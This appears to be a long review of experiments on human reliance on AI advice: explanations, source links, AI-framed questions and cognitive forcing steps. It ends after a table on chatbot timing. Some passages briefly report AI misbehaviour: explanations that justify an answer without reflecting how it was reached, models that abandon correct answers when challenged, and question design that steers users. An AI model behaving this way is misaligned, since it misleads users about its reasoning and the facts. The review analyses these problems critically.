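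The studies show that people will use an explanation if it makes errors easy to find. They don't show that ordinary explanations do this, because every wrong route contained a visible mistake, such as a line through a wall, that participants could recognize without specialist knowledge. An AI system that argues fluently from a false premise gives readers no comparably visible sign of the error.

### Which answers an explanation can verify

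Fok and Weld generalize from this observation, claiming that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the maze with a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long time to find out whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points share a colour, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring.

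Their standard is "complementary performance", meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies and judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them. People working with AI met the standard in all five of those tasks, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also met it when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

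The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results had been published, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. A stronger test would rate the explanations for verifiability before the experiment began.

The same form of explanation can help people verify one answer but not another. Suppose an AI system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. A reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But suppose the system calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to check the answer by reading the whole review, which they would have had to do without the system.

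An explanation can also let users confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. If an AI says a maze has a way out but shows a route that crosses a wall, another route may still work, so the user has to solve the maze anyway. Some answers can't be verified when they are given. No explanation can establish whether a defendant will commit another crime, since that partly depends on future events.

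### Features, similar examples and rules

Many explanations in this research describe what influenced the model. Feature-based explanations mark the parts of the input that contributed most to its output, such as words or areas of a picture. Example-based explanations show similar cases. Neither type was designed mainly to help users check an answer, and the experiments suggest that they often do this badly.

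*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared explanation styles in a study of 274 participants, who identified birds in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 photographs. One group saw no explanation, one saw the influential parts of the photograph highlighted, one saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, and one saw similar photographs with highlighting. The table gives each group's average percentages.

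| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 88.8 | 66.9 |
| Features | 33.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 |
| Examples | 49.0 | 79.3 | 65.4 |
| Both | 50.4 | 72.7 | 63.4 |

No style of explanation was measurably better than the suggestion alone. But people who saw examples, with or without highlighting, were significantly more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one than people who saw no explanation. They were also more likely than the features group to switch to a right answer, which suggests that examples made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Casolin and colleagues chose their comparisons after seeing the data, so the details need confirmation.

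In a second part of the experiment, participants had to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people with good examples guessed correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with good feature highlighting. So the examples helped people work out what the AI had concluded, but not notice that it was wrong. If a classifier confuses two similar bird species, photographs of the wrong species may well look like the bird being identified.

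Examples might be more useful to people with expert knowledge. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, who each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. The physicians saw some of the AI's diagnoses alongside four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as showing the predicted condition, while for others they could view a map of the areas that had influenced the AI.

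When the AI was right, physicians were correct in 69% of cases with the comparison images, 65% with the map and 64% with the diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, the figures were 27%, 25% and 27%. The effect of the AI being right or wrong on physicians' accuracy did not vary significantly with the form of help, although Solomon and colleagues present the comparison images as the best method. Physicians without AI help were correct in only 24% of the cases that the AI got wrong, probably because those cases were difficult, so the low figures do not prove that the AI misled anyone.

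The comparison images also showed only the predicted condition and not the other possible conditions, which better pictures wouldn't fix. An X-ray may resemble four examples of one disease but resemble four examples of another even more closely. Fok and Weld make a similar point about the task of finding the nearest of three exits in a maze. They predict that showing the shortest route to one exit would not help, but showing the shortest routes to all three would.

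Rules call for a different kind of reasoning, in which people apply general statements to the case. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared rules with examples in a task about food. Participants decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each of 24 plates. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer with four pictures of similar meals for half of the plates, and for the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognized, from which the conclusion about fat was supposed to follow.

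Participants recognized the AI's errors better with the examples, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Another 183 people, who only had to predict the AI's answers, preferred the examples. A designer who chose explanations by asking users which they liked could therefore choose the worse kind, and the users' answers would depend on the task used in the test.

The food study doesn't contradict the bird study, because it compared examples with rules, not with giving no explanation. Its participants also knew more about their subject than the bird study's did. Most people can see that a plate of churros with chocolate sauce is not like the sweet potato fries beside it. Participants could also check the ingredient lists, for instance when the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon. But they had to compare each listed item with the plate, because an inference from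 the list is reliable only if the list is correct.

### Contrast with the answer a user would probably give

When people ask why someone chose one option, they often want to know why that person didn't choose another that seemed just as good. A contrastive explanation answers that question. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) present a system that predicts which answer a layperson would probably give and explains why the AI's answer is better.

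Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The system told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her. It recommended pilates instead and explained only the difference between the two, that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the option of doing it in a group.

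The 628 participants in the analysis did five tasks alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The last five tasks measured their unaided skill, with scores adjusted for how well they had done at the start. People who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% after practising without AI. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant. When the system contrasted its answer with a random alternative, participants got 41% right. This suggests that predicting the user's likely mistake matters, but the difference between 41% and 47% was not statistically significant.

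Participants accepted 58% of wrong recommendations with both contrastive and ordinary explanations, so overreliance did not change. Accuracy during the assisted tasks was also about the same, at 56% and 58%.

The design of the AI's errors may explain why. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the system contrasted this with their second most likely mistake, so both options were wrong. A contrast can expose an error only if it includes the right answer, which a system that makes a mistake usually can't identify.

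Contrastive explanations may still reduce overreliance indirectly, because more skilled people have more knowledge to check an answer against. The study provides no direct evidence of this, and it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts, because participants took the final test right after the assisted tasks.

### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source gives users something to check that the AI system didn't write. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Theta's replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants accepted Theta's answers.

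| Reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7. On these figures, sources alone lead to more accurate decisions than sources with an explanation only if the AI is wrong in more than about 43% of cases. For most uses of a current model, people would do better with both, unless accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

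Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Clicking may not have caused the difference, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to click. Participants also spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with 1.1 when they did not, which is a lot of extra time when a mistake has hardly any consequences.

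Links can influence people who never open them. Some participants said that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they gave a different answer from Theta's because it had no sources. Judging an answer by whether it has sources is reasonable if systems provide good sources more often for right answers, but in this study right and wrong answers had links equally often. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fabricated or irrelevant links could do more harm by making wrong answers seem more credible.

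Contradictions are easier to check for, because users can find them without leaving the page. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

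The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the questions where they appeared may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Even if the effect is real, most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. Software that highlighted the conflicting sentences, as Kim and colleagues propose, might help more people notice. It would not help when an explanation is consistent but rests on a false claim. The experiment also can't show how often highlighting would make people reject a correct answer, because none of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction.

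### Reasoning text and how the answer arose

Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. This text can justify an answer without describing how the model reached it, even though it looks like a record of that process. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it describes the process accurately.

To produce explanations for their experiment, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked why it was correct. They did this for both possible answers to each question, and ChatGPT wrote a fluent justification for each. Neither justification could describe how ChatGPT had arrived at the answer, because the researchers had chosen it.

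Users often take an AI system's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while working with ChatGPT. Nine of them saw its explanations at least partly as such a record, some because the replies set out their steps one by one. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea, and one of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". If an explanation doesn't match how the system reached its answer, anyone who takes it as a record has a false belief about the system, which is a deceptive effect even when the answer is right.

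Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can verify the answer. Someone who can confirm each step of a calculation doesn't need to know whether the model followed those steps. But faithfulness becomes important when people use the explanation to judge how the system will behave in other cases. For example, a model may pick an answer because the user hinted at it, then justify the answer on other grounds. A reader who finds the justification sensible could conclude that the model will resist a misleading hint next time.

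These experiments tested supporting paragraphs, not the long reasoning text of newer models, so they don't establish whether showing such text raises or lowers overreliance. The closest comparison is the written maze routes, which listed every step. The wrong routes contained an error that a patient reader could find, but written routes did no better than the answer alone because following them took too much work. If the cost-benefit account is right, several pages of reasoning will have the same problem unless the interface directs users to the few steps that decide the answer and lets them check those steps quickly.

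## Asking questions instead of stating conclusions

If a long explanation takes too much work to check, an interface can ask the user about the one step the answer depends on. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2023) describes a version of this called AI-framed questioning, in which the system turns the information behind its judgement into a question that the user must answer.

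Suppose someone writes online that violent video games make everyone who plays them violent, and gives as proof a man who played them daily and attacked his neighbour. A system that checks arguments could respond in four steps:

1. It separates the reason (one player attacked someone) from the claim (all players become violent).
2. It judges that the claim does not follow, because one case cannot establish a rule about everybody.
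3. It withholds this verdict.
4. It asks: "If one player of violent games attacked someone, does it follow that everyone who plays them becomes violent?"

The reader now has to test the inference. With $P$ for "plays violent games", $V$ for "is violent" and $a$ for the man in the post, the flaw is that

$$P(a),\;V(a)\;\nvdash\;\forall x\,(P(x)\rightarrow V(x)).$$

A reader can see this just by imagining one peaceful player alongside the violent one, since the reasons would then be true and the claim false. A reader given the ordinary explanation, that the argument generalizes from a single case, could have accepted it without thinking about any players.

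The question is only about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A reader who rejects this argument still doesn't know whether violent games make some people more aggressive, or whether the attack took place.

### A test with socially divisive statements

Danry and colleagues had 204 participants judge the logical validity of statements on divisive social issues. They compared no feedback, an AI verdict with a causal explanation ("this is invalid because…"), and an AI-framed question. The AI system was always correct. Participants recognized logically flawed statements better with questions than in either of the other conditions, a difference that was statistically significant but not necessarily large. The study's MIT Media Lab project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 participants and adds that the questions made people more inclined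 to check additional sources.

It is surprising that questions did better than correct verdicts, because anyone who accepted every verdict would have judged every statement correctly. People who saw verdicts must therefore have overlooked or rejected some of them, which is underreliance. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends the technique as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users. The experiment could not test for overreliance, because its AI never gave a wrong output for anyone to accept.

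The improvement also concerned flawed statements, so it amounts to better discernment only if participants did not start rejecting more valid arguments too.

One of the statements, which Microsoft reproduces, shows a different limit. According to the statement, government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill "ended up being repealed". The system asked whether, if one bill in Britain did not lead to equality of opportunity, it follows that other government actions cannot achieve it either. The question makes it easy to see that this doesn't follow. But the bill became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the researchers ran their experiment. A participant could correctly reject the inference and still come to believe that Britain had repealed its equality law. This would be a deceptive effect, but a test of logical validity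 would count the answer as a success.

Heikkilä's magazine article *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense* presents the study as one way around the problem of chatbots stating falsehoods as facts. However, the participants judged short arguments about society, not a chatbot's own answers. To ask a useful question about its own answer, a chatbot would first have to detect the likely mistake, and if it could detect mistakes reliably, it could correct them instead. Questions make more sense when the system's answer is uncertain, or when a separate program checks it.

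### Ten kinds of question for a decision-maker

When doctors use AI recommendations, a bad inference is not the only thing that can go wrong. *Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would ask decision-makers about the case, including the AI's recommendation. *AI as Extraherics* (2024) makes a similar proposal for writing, where the system would prompt writers to reflect on a passage and leave the revising to them.

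Fischer and colleagues started from the Socratic method, in which a teacher uses systematic questions to bring out and test a student's assumptions. They combined an existing list of Socratic questions with a bank of more than 50 questions that people commonly have about AI systems, which designers had used to choose explanations for users. Fischer and colleagues instead turn the material for an explanation into a question for the user. For instance, if an analysis finds that a patient's age contributed most to a recommendation, the machine asks whether age is the right factor to focus on.

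The result is a taxonomy of ten kinds of question. The examples here are adapted from the medical ones that Fischer and colleagues give.

| What the question is about | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | When did the patient have the earlier operation? |
| Relevance of the data | Is this symptom the one to focus on? |
| Training data | Does the data adequately represent patients like this one? |
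| Inference from data to recommendation | Does this diagnosis follow from this symptom? |
| Alternatives | Could the findings point to another condition? |
| The doctor's own assumptions | What are you taking for granted? |
| Preferences of those affected | Does the patient strongly prefer one treatment? |
| Consequences | Could the treatment have unintended effects? |
| Ways to reach another outcome | Could a change in the patient's expectations make surgery more effective? |
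| Behaviour of the model | Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older? |

The AI-framed questioning that Danry and colleagues tested belongs in the fourth row. The other rows cover faults that a test of the inference would miss. For example, cardiovascular disease causes different symptoms in men and women, but diagnostic systems are trained mostly on data from men and often misdiagnose women. A question about the training data could alert a doctor to this, if the doctor knows or can find out what the data contained.

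Fischer and colleagues propose their taxonomy without testing it on users. They cite studies in which reflection improved doctors' diagnoses, and hypothesize from these that questions will reduce overreliance. They also advise designers to prefer open-ended questions, because people may answer yes-or-no questions without much thought. Yet the yes-or-no questions in Danry and colleagues' experiment still helped. The advice and the result could both be right, because participants in a short logic study have little reason to skip a question, whereas a doctor who has already seen the same question 40 times that week may well skip it.

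### A prototype for back pain

A later paper, *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026), describes a working prototype. The researchers copied a system that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain, and added five questions. The system predicts how likely each of three options is to succeed. One question asked whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant, given that the warning threshold is 50. Another asked when and where on the spine the patient had been operated on before.

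The most elaborate question was about what could change the outcome. The clinician picks a treatment and says whether its predicted success should go up or down. The program then calculates predictions for every combination of patient characteristics and selects the smallest change with the greatest effect. In one case it asked whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", and stated that this would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery from 23.4% to 46.3%.

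A clinician could easily take that to mean that encouraging the patient will double the chances of a good result. But a prediction model can use a characteristic that correlates with success without causing it. Patients who expect to recover may recover because their condition is milder. If so, changing their expectations would change the prediction but have little effect on the outcome. Although the question invites reflection, the statement attached to it could produce a false belief about cause and effect.

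Fischer and colleagues showed the prototype to six spine specialists and interviewed them. The specialists were mostly doubtful, saying that they already considered some of the factors, such as earlier operations, and that others, such as age, mattered less. They did see some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, or to help less experienced colleagues learn how the system works. For instance, the system counts any earlier back operation against surgery, although an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. The interviews suggested that a good question fits the case, goes beyond what clinicians routinely consider, has an answer they can act on, comes at the right moment and does not demand too much.

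Nobody measured whether the questions changed any decisions. The specialists' doubts are useful evidence about whether busy experts would tolerate the questions, but weaker evidence about whether the questions work, because people can't easily report what they tend to overlook. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants preferred the explanations that helped them less. The questionnaire that Fischer and colleagues propose for future studies has the same problem, since users would rate statements about, for example, whether the system helped them compare options.

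The prototype's questions were written in advance. The researchers also tried using a language model to write questions for new cases, although their earlier paper had advised against this for the time being because the output might be irrelevant or unreliable. They first used LIME, a method that estimates how much each characteristic counted for or against a prediction. They then gave the language model the prediction and these estimates, and prompted it to write a question asking why the clinician would choose the option despite the points against it. A few of the resulting questions mentioned variables that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician reading such a question may reasonably assume that the system took haemoglobin into account, although the question doesn't state this.

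### Short critiques beside the output

A question leaves the user to find the objection. Sarkar, Drosos and colleagues have worked on a more direct form, "provocations", which are short critiques shown beside an AI system's output. If a chatbot ranks job applicants, for example, a provocation might be that the ranking favours people with long CVs. The user still has to decide whether this is true and whether it matters. Microsoft's guidance cites Sarkar and colleagues for the claim that questions placed alongside AI output promote critical thinking. Critical thinking is different from appropriate reliance, because someone can think of several objections to a wrong answer and still accept it.

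The evidence that critiques help people find errors is more direct. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a review of about 50 papers, describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked AI-written summaries. They found 50% more mistakes when they could see the AI's critiques of its own summaries. But that figure covers only the mistakes they found, and a model told to criticize can usually find something to criticize in a good summary too.

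Another kind of note gives a relevant fact and leaves the conclusion to the user. In an example from Passi and colleagues, a chatbot names Johnny Cash as an accomplished Canadian singer, and the interface notes beside the answer that Cash was American. Like an AI-framed question, the note contains no verdict, but it supplies knowledge that users would already need in order to answer a question about logic. Their review also describes an experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which users with such background information agreed with 47% of incorrect outputs, compared with 61% for users without it. However, incorrect background information also made people more confident in their judgements.

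A user who doubts an answer may ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but this is a poor check. Passi and colleagues note that language models often apologize and change their answers when challenged, even if the first answer was right. In their example, a model changes its answer to place the Taj Mahal in Australia. To help, a question or critique has to send the user to something other than the same chatbot. Danry and colleagues' participants had a greater wish to consult additional sources, which is encouraging, although they may not act on it.

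### Questions that steer

The main objection to all these designs is that a question can steer people as strongly as an assertion. Lawyers object to leading questions for this reason, and research on eyewitnesses has shown that a question's wording can change what people remember. In the Equality Bill example, the system's question called the law "one bill" and mentioned "other" government actions. The original statement did neither. Those two additions make up the whole objection to the statement, so few readers will have doubted which answer the question favored.

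A system can steer users even if every question it asks is fair. For example, it could ask about flawed arguments for higher taxes and ignore equally flawed arguments for lower taxes. Each question would point to a real mistake, but users would still come away with the false belief that only one side argues badly.

An experiment with an AI that is always correct can't reveal how much of the benefit comes from steering. Suppose that a share $s$ of users take the question as a hint that the argument is flawed and answer accordingly, while the rest test the inference themselves and judge it correctly with probability $r$. Their accuracy is then

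$$s+(1-s)\,r$$

when the argument really is flawed, but only

$$(1-s)\,r$$

when the system has wrongly questioned a valid argument. Two quite different groups of users can look the same as long as the system makes no mistakes:

| | Flawed argument, rightly questioned | Valid argument, wrongly questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the hint, $r=80\%$ | 80% | 80% |
| Half follow the hint, $r=60\%$ | 80% | 30% |

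The first group has reasoned its way to the answer. Half of the second group has deferred to the AI, as it might have if the AI had simply stated its conclusion, and will be badly misled when the AI makes a mistake.

Danry and colleagues' comparison of questions with verdicts partly answers the objection. People did better with questions than with correct verdicts, so a question does not simply work as an assertion in another form. The questions may have made people reason, or people may follow a hint more readily than a verdict because they regard the conclusion as their own. If the second explanation is right, a misleading question would do more harm than a misleading statement. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to compare questions based on wrong judgements with wrong verdicts, which this experiment did not do.

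How well people do later without the AI gives some indirect evidence of whether its questions made them reason, since someone who only follows hints has little chance to learn. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a month-long study in which 67 people discussed news items with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. They tended to do better alone after the chatbot had asked focused questions and probed their thinking, and worse after it had given the answer at once or mainly presented facts. This fits the view that questions prompt reasoning, but the researchers found the pattern by analysing the conversations afterwards, so the questions may not have caused it. People who write out their reasons give a chatbot more to ask about, and they may already be better at judging news.

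Careful wording might reduce the steering. Fischer and colleagues consider "Can you check for symptom x?" more imposing than "Have you checked for other symptoms?", and they expect tone to matter because it affects how people respond to explanations. They have not tested this for questions. But with more open wording, such as a general invitation to consider other evidence, readers have to find the flaw themselves, whereas the narrow question about the Equality Bill points them straight to it. A designer could instead ask the same kind of question about every argument, valid or not, so that users can't infer the verdict from being asked. The system would then also have to avoid words such as "one" and "other" that reveal the answer, and users would spend time on many arguments with no flaws.

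## Making users think before they accept an answer

Users can ignore an optional question, but it is harder to ignore a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that interrupts quick acceptance and requires them to think first. For instance, the interface may hide the AI's answer until users have entered their own.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals work through checklists. Research on diagnosis suggested that doctors' mistakes often come from biases and from combining information badly, even when they have the knowledge they need. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) distinguishes two remedies. Medical schools can teach doctors about common biases, which relies on doctors remembering the lesson years later, or hospitals can add a step at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a pause before the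 diagnosis becomes final, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. According to the studies it cites, these added steps improve diagnoses more than teaching does.

Checklists are an imperfect comparison for AI systems because the people who write them know from past accidents what tends to go wrong, whereas a chatbot's designer usually can't predict which answers will be wrong or how.

### Forms of forcing

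Designers have adapted the idea to AI systems in several ways:

- Users answer first, then see the AI's answer and may revise their own. This stops the AI's answer from anchoring them, which means becoming a starting point that they don't move far enough away from.
- The AI's answer stays hidden until users request it. People sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, and they may pay more attention to an explanation they chose to open.
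- Users wait for the answer, which gives them time to form a guess and compare it with what the AI proposes.
- Users state why the answer might be wrong or what it takes for granted.
- Users complete a step that unlocks the output, such as writing down a position and a reason for it.

A delay forces users to do very little, since they can spend it thinking about something else. Having to answer first, or to unlock the AI's answer, makes them produce something. Having to state why an answer might be wrong comes too late to prevent anchoring, but it directs their attention to the output itself.

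### Replacing the carbohydrates in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues ran the founding experiment on AI recommendations with 199 online workers in the United States. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose from about ten options each time. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

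Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds. Each participant tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The table gives average percentages.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
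|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong:** accepted its choice of ingredient | – | 64 | 48 |
| **AI wrong:** picked the right ingredient | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| **AI wrong:** accepted its whole suggestion | – | 30 | 26 |
| **AI wrong:** whole replacement right | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| **All meals:** picked the right ingredient | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| **All meals:** whole replacement right | 17 | 35 | 33 |

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient. Overreliance on the whole suggestion fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not statistically significant. People without any AI did best on the meals that the AI got wrong. The AI's wrong suggestions reduced people's accuracy in picking ingredients, and the forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss.

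Overall performance did not change significantly and remained far below the AI's own 75%. If people did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing designs and 72% with ordinary ones. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, so it may be due to chance. Taken at face value, it gives a break-even error rate of roughly 21% for picking the ingredient and 44% for the whole replacement. Many current systems have much lower error rates on everyday tasks.

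The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. However, with only three wrong suggestions per person in each design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, for example between entering an answer and waiting.

Another problem with the waiting design was the message participants saw during the delay, that the AI was "processing the image", although the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance. Showing users a false reason for a delay in a product would also have a deceptive effect.

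### Trust, preference and need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This trade-off is now a standard finding in the field, but the direct evidence for it is modest. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences were not statistically significant.

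The conclusion therefore depends largely on correlations. People who trusted or liked a system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. But this doesn't show that effective designs put people off, because someone who notices an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, a tendency to seek and enjoy effortful thinking, with a four-item questionnaire. They split participants at the median score and compared the designs within each half.

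| | High need for cognition: ordinary → forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong:** accepted its choice of ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| **AI wrong:** picked the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| **AI wrong:** whole replacement right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

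All the changes in the high group were statistically significant, but in the low group only the improvement in picking the right ingredient was significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

The data are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one doesn't show that the groups differ. The improvements in picking the right ingredient were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points. The ratings are more surprising, because only the people who enjoy thinking disliked the steps that required it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition might benefit from stricter steps and still accept them.

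### Errors that people miss in AI writing

In 2026, several research groups tested similar steps with language models. Only two of the five experiments described here counted the errors people missed.

Ghosh and colleagues studied AI execution plans, which list the steps a system proposes to take to fulfill a request. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. The language model GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each. Three of the plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing or irrelevant step, which carried over into the draft.

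Participants first rated how ready the draft was. One group then picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed ("Assumptions"). Another group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed ("WhatIf"). A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers counted an error as accepted if the feedback did not identify it.

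People accepted the fewest errors after the Assumptions step and the most after the WhatIf step. Only the difference between these two steps was significant for overreliance. The Assumptions step did not do significantly better than no step, although Ghosh and colleagues present it as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. The test also treated the judgements as independent, although each person made three.

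A second analysis corrected for this, but its published results show the opposite effect, that the Assumptions step roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no step (odds ratio 0.45). A reversed sign may explain the contradiction, because the same analysis shows people doing better on drafts with errors, whereas their raw accuracy on those drafts was lower. If the sign is reversed, the Assumptions step did improve accuracy compared with no step.

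The poor result for WhatIf matters because WhatIf is similar to asking users why an answer might be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues describe the 2021 experiment as evidence for that technique, but none of the experiment's three forcing designs used it.

Participants were poor judges of which step worked. The four groups did not differ significantly in how much critical thinking they reported. Participants also rated doing both steps as more helpful than doing either one, although doing both did not significantly reduce the number of errors they accepted.

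The other experiment that counted missed errors tested making users unlock a chatbot's writing help. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had an ordinary chatbot from the start. In the "Engage-to-Unlock" group, the chatbot offered only guidance until a language model found a position and at least one supporting claim in the participant's essay. After that, it would also write text. Each person in a third group got access after the same delay as someone in the unlocking group, regardless of what they had written. A fourth group wrote without AI.

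Afterwards, without any assistance, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support. The table compares the unlocking group with the group that had the ordinary chatbot.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 min | 28.0 min |
| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 min | 17.4 min |
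| Share of the essay that matched the chatbot's text | 47% | 27% |
| Flawed passages spotted and correctly classified | 38% | 44% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly across the four groups, ranging from about 62% to 66%. Participants as a whole recognized only 49% of the flawed passages. When people in the unlocking group spotted a flaw, they more often identified its type correctly (90% against 78%).

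Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort helped people understand the sources, which made later checking faster. That is plausible, but people who wrote the whole essay themselves took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages, longer than the unlocking group. Since the pay was fixed, participants who had spent longer on their essays may instead have hurried through the second task. If so, hurrying did not measurably reduce their accuracy.

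The group with a matched delay took 20.3 minutes, which suggests that having to unlock access has an effect beyond the wait itself. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where this group got access, the writer had not yet stated a position and a supporting claim. But the researchers recruited this group separately, and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting access. The experiment also used passages that did not come from the chatbot participants had been using, so it measured how well they judged other AI text afterwards, not how often they accepted errors from that chatbot.

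### Effects on reasoning, memory and learning

The other three experiments did not count accepted errors. They measured whether people produced better arguments, remembered more or learned more.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use a chatbot. Their 393 participants played members of a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They read seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. The experiment crossed four kinds of chatbot access with time limits of 10 or 30 minutes. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for faults such as fabrications. The table gives the average scores.

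| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

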